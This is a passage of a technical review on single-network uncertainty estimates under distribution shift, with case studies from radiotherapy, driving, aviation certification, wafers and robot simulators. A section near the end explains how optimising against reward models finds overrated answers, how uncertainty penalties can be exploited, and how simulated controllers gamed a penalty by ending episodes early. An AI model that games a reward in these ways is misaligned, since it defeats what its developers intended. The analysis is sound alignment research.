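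The variance-head ensemble had the best coverage on hearts, skin lesions and buildings but the worst on cell nuclei, where the fixed-width conformal intervals did best. On the validation images of nuclei, the variance head's intervals were wider than the conformal ones, averaging 1,212 pixels against 994. On images from the new hospitals, either its intervals must have become much narrower or its errors much larger. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain the result, but it shows that intervals that vary with the input can be less safe than fixed-width ones.

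### Whether rejecting unfamiliar images restores coverage

A system could keep its old intervals and reject the images for which they are no longer reliable. Gustafsson and colleagues tested this on the network with a variance head. They fitted a mixture of four Gaussians to the features that its ResNet34 passes to the output heads, and treated an image as unfamiliar if its features had low density under this model. They set the threshold to reject 5% of the validation images, then measured coverage on the test images that remained.

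| Task | Coverage, all images | Coverage, accepted images | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell count, wider range | 54% | 89% | 54% |
| Chair angle, wider range | 62% | 90% | 66% |
| Wealth | 84% | 85% | 94% |
| Heart chamber volume | 73% | 75% | 71% |
| Brain tumour size | 87% | 88% | 97% |
| Skin lesion size | 80% | 82% | 85% |
| Area of cell nuclei | 59% | 60% | 91% |
| Area of buildings | 70% | 77% | 65% |

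Rejection nearly solved the problem on the synthetic tasks but barely helped on most of the real ones. On the wider cell-count test, the intervals for rejected images contained only about 14% of the targets, as calculated from the table, so the density model was rejecting bad predictions. On the heart images, the model rejected 29% of the images, but by the same calculation their intervals were nearly as good as the others, containing about 68% of the targets compared with 75% for accepted images.

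Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need a better density model than a mixture of Gaussians. Neither changing the number of Gaussians nor using the distance to the nearest training images made a consistent difference. Another possible reason is that the features can change in ways that do not affect the error, as with the red cars in the detection tests.

Scores from the networks' own outputs did worse than the density model on the synthetic tasks. When training left out images with 50 to 150 cells, rejecting by the variance head's predicted variance removed only 3% of the test images, and coverage stayed at about 65%. Rejecting by disagreement within the variance-head ensemble lowered the ensemble's coverage from 71% to 68%. This can happen because images with high disagreement also get wide intervals, which are more likely to contain the target.

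These results date from 2023 and cover small images and one architecture. Gustafsson and colleagues did not test ZigZag, Δ-UQ or any other design that compares several answers from one network. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022), Postels and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about methods that estimate uncertainty in a single pass, mostly from hidden features. In image classification and segmentation, those methods detected unfamiliar inputs well but were poorly calibrated under gradual shifts.

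### Noise added to tabular data

Choi and colleagues tested HCM, their magnitude-and-direction method, on six standard tabular datasets. They trained on clean data and added Gaussian noise with a variance of 5 to every input feature at test time. If the features had a variance of 1, as is common after preprocessing, the noise's standard deviation was more than twice theirs, which is a much harsher change than a new season or scanner.

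The table compares HCM with the best result on each measure from an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout or evidential regression. The best competitor varies by measure.

| Dataset | Spearman correlation, HCM / best other | Calibration error, HCM / best other | Prediction error, HCM / best other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.67 / 0.79 | 37.4 / 29.1 | 76.3 / 43.5 |
| Energy | 0.83 / 0.77 | 8.3 / 17.2 | 27.4 / 33.4 |
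| Kin8nm | 0.53 / 0.23 | 0.43 / 0.31 | 0.68 / 0.40 |
| Power plant | 0.97 / 0.71 | 57.8 / 39.9 | 387 / 48.6 |
| Wine | 0.78 / 0.62 | 2.17 / 1.45 | 5.36 / 2.47 |
| Yacht | 0.86 / 0.91 | 1.48 / 0.09 | 13.9 / 2.02 |

HCM, which has no separate uncertainty head or density model, ranked the errors best on four datasets but had the lowest calibration error on only one. Choi and colleagues do not report coverage for these tests.

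The scores were also converted to confidence values, scaled so that every validation example had a confidence of at least 0.9. Once the noise began, HCM's confidence fell clearly on all six datasets. The ensemble's confidence fell on three, and the confidence of dropout and evidential regression hardly changed. A drop in HCM's confidence can therefore show a user that conditions have changed, even though its score does not give the size of the error.

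HCM's predictions also became much less accurate. On the power-plant data, its mean absolute error on clean validation data was about 3.5, but its root mean squared error with noise was 387. The architecture may explain this, though Choi and colleagues did not test it. The hidden layers are piecewise linear, so far outside the training data each output can grow roughly in proportion to the distance. HCM multiplies two such outputs, a magnitude and a direction, so its prediction can grow with the square of the distance.

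The score contains the same product, since u = |R̂‖d̂‖ − R̂|. Enormous predictions would therefore have large errors and large scores, producing a high correlation. An engineer could catch many of these cases without the score by checking whether the prediction is physically possible. The advantage may also be smaller for image networks, whose outputs often drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs instead of growing.

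### Widening the error bars where the density is low

Later work has used feature density to widen the intervals instead of rejecting inputs. *Density-Regression* (Bui and Liu, 2024) starts with a network that outputs a mean and a variance, then freezes its feature layers and fits a normalising flow, a neural network that estimates a probability density, to the training features. The method adds a variance output and a density model, but a prediction still takes one pass.

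For an input with features z and density p(z), the variance is

σ² = e^(−s(z)) / (2p(z))

where s(z) is a learned linear function of the features. Halving the density doubles the variance. In the formula for the mean, the density cancels out, so an unfamiliar input gets a wider interval around the same prediction.

Bui and Liu prove that the method is distance-aware, meaning its uncertainty always rises with the distance between an input's features and the training features. This property determines how inputs rank by uncertainty, but not how wide their intervals are. The formula doubles σ whenever the density falls to a quarter of its previous value, other things being equal, but coverage holds only if the errors also double. The training data provide no way to check this in regions without training examples.

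Bui and Liu tested the method on tasks including weather forecasting and depth estimation, and describe its uncertainty estimates under distribution shift as competitive with those of other modern methods. They claim its main advantage is that it is smaller and faster. The proof supports a better ranking but not a general advantage in coverage.

In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) measured coverage directly for two networks that locate road users in three dimensions, one using cameras and the other using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Both networks have a separate head that predicts a variance for each object's position and size, and a similar quantity for its orientation. The group added normalising flows that estimate how closely each detected object's features resemble those of correct detections in training.

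The ordinary correction multiplies each variance by a constant fitted on held-out data. The density-aware version rescales the variance and then multiplies it by

1 + γ tanh(c·d)

where d measures how far the object's log density lies from the held-out average, and c is fitted on the same held-out data. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so γ limits the size of the correction and prevents extreme densities from producing absurd error bars. To guarantee a positive variance at every density, γ cannot exceed 1. Low density can then at most double the variance, which widens the error bars by 41%. If a snowstorm doubled the errors, this factor alone could not restore coverage.

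Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted the corrections on ordinary driving data and tested them on corrupted versions of the same kind of data, with ten types of corruption at three severities. The table gives the miscalibration area, which compares stated and observed coverage at every confidence level. For comparison, Gaussian errors twice as large as stated would give an area of 0.20.

| Detector and quantity | Ordinary correction, clean → corrupted | Density-aware correction, clean → corrupted |
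|---|---|---|
| Camera, position | 0.017 → 0.038 | 0.015 → 0.035 |
| Camera, size | 0.021 → 0.042 | 0.021 → 0.042 |
| Camera, orientation | 0.081 → 0.103 | 0.081 → 0.095 |
| Lidar, position | 0.015 → 0.053 | 0.015 → 0.040 |
| Lidar, size | 0.019 → 0.051 | 0.018 → 0.039 |
| Lidar, orientation | 0.060 → 0.084 | 0.060 → 0.081 |

The ordinary correction helped much less under corruption. For lidar positions, it reduced the variance head's miscalibration area by 0.032 on clean data but by only 0.011 on corrupted data. Using density reversed about a third of the deterioration for lidar positions and sizes, and almost none for camera positions and sizes. Unlike HCM's advantage, this one is in coverage, but it is modest and requires both a variance head and a density model.

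Beemelmanns and colleagues also compared their flows with a mixture of Gaussians, and the more flexible flows brought little improvement in this test. For camera positions under corruption, the area was 0.035 with the flows and 0.036 with the mixture, while the flows took 9 milliseconds per batch of 300 objects and the mixture took 0.6. This is some evidence against the suggestion that better density models would close the gap on real images.

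The miscalibration area includes only detections close enough to a real object to qualify as correct. It leaves out cars that the detector misses in heavy snow, which have no interval to test, and boxes placed too far from any car. The figures therefore probably understate the effect of bad weather on the whole system.

Moving to another city affected the calibration of position estimates more than the corruptions did. A camera detector trained and calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore had a miscalibration area for position of 0.086 with the ordinary correction and 0.084 with the density-aware one. The comparison with the corruption test is rough because the Boston detector had less training data. Beemelmanns and colleagues suggest that the geometry of objects changes little between cities. If so, the features of objects in Singapore may resemble those from Boston even where the errors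 have grown, which would leave a density model little to detect.

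## Use in safety-critical systems: reasons, case studies and limits

A safety system can respond to a high uncertainty score by discarding the prediction, slowing the machine down, handing control to a simpler fallback controller or calling a person. The requirements the score must meet are different for each action.

### From score to action

A radiotherapy clinic that has time to check 5 of 50 automatically predicted treatment plans needs the uncertainty scores only to rank the plans by error. It checks the five plans with the highest scores, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter.

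Switching to a fallback also requires a threshold, which depends on how much harm an unacceptable error does compared with an unnecessary switch. If the error does 200 times as much harm, and the fallback avoids it, the system should switch whenever the probability of such an error exceeds about 1 in 200. Ranking inputs by uncertainty does not give that probability. The threshold must work on inputs unlike those used to set it, and false alarms can outnumber correct ones when anomalies are rare.

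A safety margin based on a network's reported uncertainty is reliable only if that uncertainty is calibrated. Suppose a car's network estimates that an obstacle is 20 m away, with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the car can brake at 5 m/s². To leave a margin of three standard deviations, the car must be able to stop within 17 m, which limits its speed to √(2 × 5 × 17) = 13 m/s. If the errors are Gaussian and the reported uncertainty is right, the obstacle is closer than 17 m in about 1 in 740 cases. If the true standard deviation is 3 m, the obstacle is closer than 17 m in 16% of cases, and the same three-standard-deviation margin would require a speed of at most 10.5 m/s.

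Combining sensors needs calibration too, because the usual method weights each reading by one over its variance. If a camera reports a standard deviation of 1 m and a radar reports 2 m, the camera gets 80% of the weight. If the camera's true standard deviation is 3 m, it should get only 31%.

### Why use one network

A controller that runs 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each decision. If one pass through the network takes 3 milliseconds, two passes fit easily, but ten fit only if the hardware can run them in parallel. A single network also has a fixed running time, needs memory for only one model, and can compute its uncertainty score during operation without knowing the correct answers.

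The savings in computation grow with the number of predictions a system makes. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a network that predicts a robot's next state, so that a walking controller can learn from simulated movement. Each update of the controller uses 4,096 simulated robots for 100 steps, which requires 409,600 predictions from one network or about two million from five separate networks.

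A network's own uncertainty score can fail along with its prediction. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists redundancy and real-time monitoring among the basic tools of safety engineering. A self-reported score provides monitoring but little redundancy, because it is computed from the same input as the prediction. If a camera freezes on an ordinary-looking picture, for example, the uncertainty score may stay low, whereas a separate check of the image's timestamp would catch the fault.

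### Tests for certification

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) proposes tests for a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway approach. The controller must decide whether to land or abort while it can still abort safely. The network may report a range that includes unsafe positions when the aircraft is safe, but it must not report only safe positions when the aircraft is unsafe.

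Valentin therefore makes the calibration test one-sided. An interval with a stated probability p must contain the true value at least a share p of the time:

P(y is in the interval) ≥ p

A 95% interval that contains 99% of the true values passes. The inequality does not limit the width of the intervals, so a network could pass even if its intervals were so wide that the aircraft always aborted.

The test allows a 10% margin for random variation. Intervals with a stated level of 99% would therefore pass with coverage of about 89%, although they would miss the true value eleven times as often as stated. A system that depends on misses being rare would need a smaller margin and more data.

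Valentin also requires networks to pass the test within subgroups, such as daytime and dusk. Each subgroup needs about 10,000 examples to keep the chance of failing a perfectly calibrated network below 1%. Testing all 20 combinations of five times of day and four kinds of weather would take about 200,000 examples.

For anomaly rejection, Valentin defines in-distribution inputs by how networks perform on them rather than by their similarity to the training images. An input is in-distribution if it has a correct answer and networks retrained with different random seeds or settings give similar predictions with well-calibrated uncertainty. A runway picture with an eagle in one corner could therefore be acceptable even if no training picture contained an eagle.

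A single network cannot apply this definition in flight, because it refers to many networks. Engineers could apply it beforehand by retraining the network several times, finding the test images on which the versions disagree, and checking whether the single network's score rejects those images. Even when the versions agree, their prediction may be wrong, because models with a similar structure can extrapolate in the same wrong way, as Valentin notes.

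### Official guidance in aviation

A concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more advanced automation for later. EASA lists the uncertainties of machine learning among the main challenges, and presents the paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance.

In 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, due in 2026, was to apply them to the rules for each part of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

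An earlier study, EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II*, covers out-of-distribution inputs and the validation of uncertainty estimates separately in its safety assessment. According to Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, certification guidance already requires that environmental conditions be monitored during operation and checked to match the training distribution.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is allowed to operate, for example only at certain altitudes, in daylight, or in weather without snow or fog. A clock, an altimeter and a weather sensor can check these limits independently of the network. Valentin objects that no list of conditions is complete, because one can always add another property. A self-reported score could help with conditions the list omits, such as an unusual reflection on the runway, while the independent sensors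 cover cases where the network is confidently wrong.

Other bodies also limit what the first approved systems may do. The draft joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) covers only models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they enter service. It goes up to development assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) also recommends that early systems use fixed models within a defined operational design domain. Fixing the model keeps the relation between input and score constant, but a change in conditions can still make an old calibration wrong.

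### Semiconductor wafers

Choi and colleagues, who include Samsung engineers, applied HCM, their magnitude-and-direction method, in manufacturing. The network uses measurements of reflected light to predict the three-dimensional shape of holes etched into a wafer, and the factory wants to identify wafers whose predicted shapes are unreliable. They added no artificial noise because the industrial signals were already noisy enough.

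| Measure | HCM | Ensemble | MC dropout | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with error | 0.84 | 0.32 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| Spearman correlation with error | 0.76 | 0.12 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Coverage at 1σ | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.679 | 0.682 |
| Coverage at 3σ | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Calibration error | 2.31 | 4.19 | 4.02 | 2.26 |
| Average prediction error | 5.40 | 4.68 | 6.56 | 4.79 |

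HCM's ranking was by far the best. The evidential network tended to report more certainty where its errors were larger, so an engineer who used its scores to choose wafers for inspection could do worse than by choosing at random. HCM's advantage is larger here than in the depth test, possibly because the target describes a shape with several numbers, so its direction carries information that the direction of a duplicated drag coefficient does not.

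HCM's three-sigma intervals missed 8.4% of the samples instead of the expected 0.3%, and all three competing methods had better coverage at that width. The results support using HCM to choose wafers for a second measurement, but not using three times its stated uncertainty as a manufacturing tolerance.

HCM's average prediction error was 15% higher than the ensemble's. A factory could use a more accurate network for the predictions and HCM only for the scores, but it would have to test the combination, because HCM's scores describe errors in HCM's own predictions.

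Choi and colleagues report that HCM consistently gave samples with large errors a confidence below 0.1. They rescaled the confidence values to spread them evenly between 0 and 1, so about a tenth of the samples fall below 0.1 even in a batch with no bad predictions. A fixed limit on the score before rescaling, based on the largest acceptable error, avoids this problem. However, HCM's error bound works in only one direction, so a low score does not show that a wafer's prediction is accurate.

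### A small autonomous car

*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving car with a camera and an onboard computer. One network takes a camera image and predicts the probability p that the car will still be safely on the track up to 50 steps later. An overhead camera, which the car does not need in normal use, supplied the labels by measuring how far the car strayed from its path.

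A second model, trained on ordinary driving, reconstructs the camera images and predicts how they will change. Its reconstruction error gives an image score ρ. A control score δ combines the uncertainty of its predictions with unusual steering patterns. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and together they set a temperature T that reduces the safety network's confidence:

T = T₀ · exp(aρ + bδ)

adjusted p = sigmoid(logit(p)/T)

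Here logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), sigmoid is its inverse, and T₀, a and b are constants fitted on held-out driving data and artificially altered data. If p is 0.95, a temperature of 2 reduces it to 0.81 and a temperature of 4 to 0.68.

Temperature scaling cannot move a probability from above 0.5 to below it, so a controller that stops the car when p falls below 0.5 would act the same way with or without it. Scaling matters only if the controller slows down gradually or requires a higher probability, such as 0.9. The full method also averages the predictions for the original image and eight slightly altered copies, which can move p across 0.5.

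The group tested the car in darkness, with a blurred camera, with errors added to its steering and throttle, and with delayed or frozen images. The fitting data contained none of these faults. Averaged over the four conditions, the calibration error was 0.274 without correction, 0.184 with the best existing method and 0.116 with the new method. The new method's error on ordinary driving was 0.121. Its stated probabilities were therefore still wrong by about 12 percentage points on average, which is too much for a rule that requires a 99% chance of staying on the track.

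The safety network's own confidence hardly detected the faults, with an AUROC of 0.54 compared with 0.83 for reconstruction error. In an earlier test, reconstruction error did worse than chance at distinguishing house numbers from varied photographs. It probably worked better here because the training images all came from one indoor track, so almost any change looked unusual.

Adding the control score raised the AUROC only to 0.834 and made no significant difference to calibration. Mao and colleagues explain that a steering fault soon pushes the car off its normal path, where the images look unfamiliar. This helps detection, but the alarm may come only after the car has started to leave that path. They leave using the score to control the car for future work, so the experiment does not show whether an alarm would come early enough to keep the car on the track.

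### Proton therapy

Huet-Dastarac, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in *Can Input Reconstruction Be Used to Directly Estimate Uncertainty*, using a network that predicts the radiation dose for patients with head and neck cancer. They added a second branch that reconstructs the patient's CT scan from the same internal features the network uses to predict the dose, and used the reconstruction error as the uncertainty score. The branch exists only to provide this score, so the design doesn't count as having "no extra head", even in the loose sense.

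The extra branch made no statistically significant difference to the dose predictions. Across 55 patients, the correlation between the reconstruction score and the dose error was 0.620, compared with 0.447 for an ensemble of 20 networks and at most 0.613 for Monte Carlo dropout. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.620 figure is about 0.42 to 0.76 by a standard approximation, so the test does not establish that reconstruction ranks errors better than either of the other methods.

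The reconstruction error distinguished unfamiliar patients more clearly than the ensemble's score did. The training patients all had cancer of the oropharynx, the middle part of the throat, while ten other patients had cancers elsewhere in the head and neck. Both measures separated the two groups without overlap, but the gap relative to the spread was about 15 times as large for reconstruction error. Reconstruction error takes no extra passes to compute, whereas the ensemble and dropout needed 20. The time saved matters when a patient has to lie still while staff adapt the treatment plan.

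Ten patients are too few for a safety claim. A method that misses a quarter of such patients would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. The ten patients also had no proton dose plans, so the test shows that their scans looked different but not that the predicted doses were wrong.

Huet-Dastarac and colleagues suggest sending flagged patients to a clinician or to a network trained on more similar cases. A single score for the whole patient is enough for that, but not for setting a dose margin around the spinal cord, which requires knowing where in the body the dose is uncertain.

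### A learned simulator for a legged robot

The simulator that Singh audited feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so errors accumulate. Five output heads predict the robot's next state, and the disagreement among them is used as the measure of uncertainty. During training, the system subtracts this disagreement from the controller's reward to discourage it from relying on movements that the simulator can't predict reliably.

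After 100 steps, or two seconds of walking, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, but only 4.6% of the errors were within one stated standard deviation, instead of the expected 68%. The correlation was high partly because disagreement and error both grow during a run. With the run and the step held fixed, it was 0.42. From the eighth step on, disagreement still ranked errors better than a step counter did.

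Singh found three reasons for the wrong scale. Disagreement between the heads was too small even at the first step. The heads share 89% of their parameters and the same memory of the robot's past, which limits how much their predictions can differ. After each step, every head receives the average of the five predictions, which erases their earlier differences. Letting each head continue from its own prediction raised coverage at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%.

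Each head also has a variance output, but the system trains it by drawing a random sample from the predicted distribution and measuring the squared error. The expected loss is

(μ − y)² + σ²

which is smallest when σ is zero, whatever the noise. After training, each head's stated standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than its error one step ahead. The controller never uses this output.

The disagreement must be multiplied by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps to cover 68% of the errors. A designer can correct a constant factor by adjusting the weight of the reward penalty, but not one that changes along the run. A weight that is right for the first step would make the penalty at step 100 about a fifth of what it should be.

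Fitting a separate multiplier for each number of steps brought one-sigma coverage close to its target. But at 100 steps, the two-sigma intervals covered only 84% of the errors instead of 95%, because very large errors were more common than in a Gaussian distribution. The results may also be optimistic, since the simulator may have been trained on the same recordings.

Ranking whole simulators also proved easier than detecting failure during a run. A signal based on comparing predicted joint angles with predicted joint speeds ranked simulators well, but its AUROC for detecting individual bad steps was 0.54. Correcting the simulator with the robot's true state whenever this signal flagged a step left 10% more error than making the same number of corrections on a fixed schedule. Singh used only simulated data.

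### Optimising a learned measure of what people value

Researchers trying to make AI systems act as people intend face a similar problem with reward models, which are networks that learn from human judgments to predict how highly people would rate an output, such as an answer or a planned action. Developers then train another model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings.

Error bars on the ratings could help in several ways. Developers could ask people to judge the outputs with the most uncertain ratings, which requires only ranking. A system could refuse to act on a rating for an unfamiliar situation. It could also optimise a cautious score,

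r − kσ

where r is the predicted rating, σ is its uncertainty and k sets the degree of caution. With k = 1, an ordinary answer rated 8 ± 1 scores 7, and a strange one rated 10 ± 4 scores 6, so the system chooses the ordinary answer.

Searching for highly rated answers also selects for overrated ones. If 1,000 answers are equally good and their ratings have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, the top-rated answer will be overrated by 3.2 points on average. Searching through more answers finds larger errors, so a reward model that is accurate on typical answers can be badly wrong about the one selected.

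Search is especially likely to find faults when the uncertainty is computed from the rating itself. For example, a reward model might output only the probability p that a person would approve of an answer. The implied variance is p(1 − p), which goes to zero as p approaches 1. An answer that wrongly receives p = 0.999 therefore has a high rating and almost no uncertainty, so the uncertainty penalty barely lowers its score.

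Other designs without an uncertainty head are only partly protected. HCM's score depends on the length of the predicted direction, so a search can raise the predicted magnitude without limit while that length stays at one and the uncertainty at zero. ZigZag, the two-pass method, does not flag a falsely high rating if the second pass returns the same rating, which always happens in a network that copies its second argument. These weaknesses follow from the formulas, but experiments are needed to determine how easily a search would find them in a trained network.

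When a system searches for highly rated answers, a separate uncertainty estimate makes it less likely to choose a bad one, because a bad answer then needs both a falsely high rating and low uncertainty. This protection is limited if the search is long. Suppose 1,000 of a million possible answers have falsely high ratings and the uncertainty score catches 99% of them. Ten remain, and a long search may find one. Detection metrics such as AUROC measure performance on randomly chosen inputs, so they don't show how well the score works on answers that an optimiser has selected for their high ratings.

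Experiments on reward models also support caution about separate estimates. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the members shared some errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training. Singh found a similar pattern in robots, where five independently trained simulators were twice as well calibrated at 100 steps as five heads on a shared network.

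In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a distribution of ratings and used its uncertainty to limit optimisation. Training stayed useful for more steps and reached a higher peak than with the other methods they tested. This is evidence that an uncertainty penalty can delay exploitation. Neither study compared a separate uncertainty estimate with one read from the rating itself, so the claim that an estimate read from the rating is easier to exploit still rests mainly on the argument about p(1 − p).

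A penalty can also distort behaviour, as it did with the robot simulator. In simulators whose heads' predictions differed more than the original's, controllers learned to end their imagined episodes immediately. This avoided the penalty, but they learned nothing about walking. A reward model with a badly scaled penalty could similarly give high scores to empty or evasive answers.

Calibration is also harder to check for human values than for drag. A wind tunnel can measure a car's true drag, but the available data on values are people's judgments, which may be inconsistent or mistaken. A reward model could predict those judgments with perfectly calibrated uncertainty and still be wrong about what people would want after careful thought. Retraining the model many times would not reveal this error if every version learned from the same flawed judgments.

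### Confidence stated in text

Language models can report uncertainty by writing a number after their answer, such as "80% confident". *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) trained models to do this with a reward of c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is p, which gives an expected reward of p². The model therefore also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. A logarithmic penalty could instead favour a deliberately wrong answer, which would earn zero with a stated confidence of 0%, while an answer with a 10% chance of being correct would earn at most −0.23 on average. Training ties the stated number directly to correctness, unlike the distance between ZigZag's two passes, so the number works like an uncertainty head written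 in text. The paper reports better calibration than ordinary reinforcement learning on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, with no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, however, the calibration error often remained high, and the models could still give high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.
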